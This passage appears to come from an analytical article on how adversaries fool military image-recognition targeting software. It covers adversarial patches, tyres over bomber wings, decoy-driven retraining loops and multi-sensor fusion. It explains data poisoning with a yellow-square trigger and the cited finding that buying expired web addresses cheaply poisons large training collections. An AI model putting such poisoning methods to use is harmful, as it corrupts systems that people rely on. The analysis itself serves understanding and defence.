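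These tests were still much easier for the attacker than a war would be. The researchers knew which software they were trying to fool, while an enemy would probably have to guess. Light, weather, dirt and distance also change how a patch looks. Shack, Petrovic and Saukh found in 2024 that a patch's performance differed by up to 64 percent between digital and physical tests, even after they tried to match the conditions. Their tests did not use overhead images, so the figure is only a rough guide.

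Simpler disguises, which require no knowledge of a model's weights, may be a more immediate threat. Russian crews have laid car tyres on the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in September 2024 that this made it hard for many image-recognition models to identify the object as a plane. The models' training data probably included few pictures of planes covered in tyres, and developers can correct that by adding more.

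In data poisoning, an attacker adds false or mislabelled examples to the training data so that the software learns the wrong associations. For example, the attacker might add pictures of launchers with a yellow square on the roof, all labelled as lorries. The software would still recognise ordinary launchers and pass ordinary tests, but it might miss any launcher with a yellow square.

Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that tampering with training images could be cheap. Some public collections of training images are lists of web addresses, and some of those addresses had expired. For $60, the researchers could have bought enough expired addresses to control 0.01 percent of the images in a large collection, which would be 40,000 images in a collection of 400 million. A military that trains its software on its own classified footage is much less exposed to this method.

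An enemy could corrupt even classified training data with a good decoy. If analysts record a bombed decoy as a confirmed launcher and developers retrain the software on confirmed strikes, the software will learn to classify things resembling the decoy as launchers. It may then flag more decoys, and each one bombed will make the software appear to be improving.

### Whether several sensors can defeat a decoy

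Many engineers would argue that a system combining different sensors should reject a plywood launcher, which looks right to a camera but gives off no heat or radio signals. A test in Laos gave some support for combining sensors. In the spring of 1971, Task Force Alpha tried a sensor that picked up electrical pulses from petrol engines. Operators heard trucks 6 percent of the time when they switched on microphones at random, and 50 percent of the time when they waited until a nearby engine sensor had responded.

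That was a large improvement, but the engine sensor could not detect diesel vehicles, and the enemy was using more diesel-powered tanks and bulldozers. An operator who waited for both signals would have missed these vehicles.

The same trade-off applies to a modern system. Suppose a plywood launcher has a 60 percent chance of fooling a camera and a 10 percent chance each of fooling a heat sensor and a radio receiver. If the three chances are independent, it fools all three sensors 0.6 percent of the time. Adding a heater and a cheap transmitter might raise the last two chances to 80 percent each, and the decoy would then fool all three sensors 38 percent of the time. Combining sensors still helps because it makes a convincing decoy more expensive, but an adversary could build one.

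Requiring all three sensors to agree also makes launchers easier to hide. If each sensor independently detects 90 percent of real launchers, all three will agree on only about 73 percent. If one sensor relies on radio signals, a crew that keeps its radio off will escape altogether. A commander can accept targets on the evidence of two sensors, but he will then bomb more decoys.

In June 2025 Ukrainian drones struck Russian bombers deep inside Russia, including some with tyres on their wings. The tyres might confuse an image-recognition model, but they did not save those planes. People were steering the drones with help from software, and could see from close up what they were attacking.

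In Iran, Maven combined several kinds of sensor, yet American intelligence estimated that most of the pre-war missiles survived. This shows that an enemy with deep tunnels can keep much of its force even when the attacker has many kinds of sensor, because most of them cannot detect a missile underground. The case did not test whether Maven could recognise decoys.
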